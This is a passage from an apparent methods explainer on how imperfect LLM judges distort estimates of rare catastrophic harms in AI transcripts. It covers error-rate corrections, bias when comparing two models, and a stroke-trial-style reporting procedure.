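Sensitivity is hard to measure because few catastrophes are known. If a judge flags 19 of 20 known cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 75% to almost 100%, and the estimated number of catastrophes could range from 95 to 127. The known cases may also be easier to notice than the rest. If the judge catches 95% of the known cases but only half of all real catastrophes, the evaluator will report 100 catastrophes when the true number is 192.

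A tiny error in specificity does more damage, because it applies to almost every transcript. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or pushes it below zero. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that shows why:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n transcripts, θ is the true rate, q₁ is the judge's sensitivity and q₀ is its specificity. People have labelled m₁ catastrophes and m₀ other transcripts to measure the judge's errors. With a true rate of 1 in 1,000, θ² is one in a million, so the sensitivity term almost disappears and the specificity term dominates. If people have labelled 1,000 harmless transcripts, the standard error is about 3.4 per 1,000, more than three times the true rate. They would have to label about 90,000 harmless transcripts to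 make the specificity term as small as the sampling error from 100,000 transcripts.

Lee and colleagues also ask when it is better to estimate the rate from human labels alone, without the judge. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. For all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to correct the judge. For the rare catastrophes in the example, their formula implies that the corrected estimate has about 11 times the variance of an estimate from human labels alone.

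Using the judge as a filter is more practical. People can read all 1,094 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms, which leaves 95 confirmed catastrophes and removes the need to know the specificity. They still have to allow for the catastrophes the judge missed. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help little, because only five of the 98,906 are catastrophes. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and that result would still be compatible with about 300 missed cases. Planted failures are a better way to measure sensitivity, provided they are as hard to notice as real ones.

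Comparing two models adds another risk, because a judge's error rates may differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of measuring those error rates once and applying the same correction to both models. Suppose that the judge's specificity for severe or catastrophic harm is 97.5% on model A's transcripts and 99% on model B's, perhaps because A writes in an alarming style. With a sensitivity of 95% for both, the judge flags about 34 of A's transcripts and 29 of B's. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 99% for both, the corrected counts are 26 for A and 20 for B. The true counts are 10 and 20, so the corrected counts wrongly show A causing severe or catastrophic harm more often than B.

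Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Judge models marked exam answers from two AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, a comparison that applied the same correction to both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, separately for each model. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, hardly better than guessing. A low J is a warning because the correction divides by J, which magnifies any error.

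However, a high J isn't enough when failures are rare. The judge in the catastrophe example has a J of 0.94, but its corrected rate is still unreliable.

The correction extends to scales with more than two grades, but the evaluator then needs the whole confusion matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with central tendency bias that graded 1,000 papers on a six-grade scale. Fifty papers deserved the lowest grade, but the judge gave it to about 40 on average. The corrected estimate was about 54. The correction also made the estimates less stable. For one middle grade, it raised the standard error from 3.4 papers to 11.8.

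A five-grade scale has 20 error rates to estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used grades before correcting for these errors. For A and B, merging "severe" with "catastrophic" would hide the difference between five catastrophes and one. With so few cases, people can read each one instead.

### A reporting procedure

Some stroke trials already plan to analyse the same grades in several ways. The protocol *International Care Bundle Evaluation in Cerebral Hemorrhage Research (I-CATCHER)* makes the utility-weighted mRS the main outcome of a trial on bleeding in the brain. It also lists an ordinal analysis, deaths, disability (grades 3 to 5), and death and disability together (grades 3 to 6) as separate outcomes. An evaluator of AI behaviour could follow a similar plan.

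1. Keep the raw grades. Store every judge's grade for every transcript, along with the judge's version and instructions. Other people can then apply their own weights, and the evaluator can correct for strictness later.

2. Fix the critical cut point before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who wants to promote model B can choose "any harm", and someone who wants to promote model A can choose "severe or worse". The cut point should be the grade at which somebody would act differently, for example by delaying a release.

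3. Show the count for every grade, and the difference between the models at every cut point with its confidence interval. If the report includes a weighted total, state the weights and how far they would have to change to reverse the ranking.

4. Report agreement by grade. A random check of 100 of A's transcripts would include only one severe or catastrophic case on average. People should therefore regrade all 30 such cases from the two models, plus a random sample from each lower grade, without seeing the judge's grades. The lower grades matter because they contain so many transcripts. If people found one severe failure in a sample of 50 from A's 900 "harmless" transcripts, that would suggest about 18 in the whole group, more than the judge had found anywhere.

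5. Count catastrophic cases separately, have a person confirm each one, and describe what happened. Give a confidence interval even when the count is very low. One catastrophe in 1,000 transcripts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000, and five are compatible with 1.6 to 11.6. If a third model had caused none, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000.
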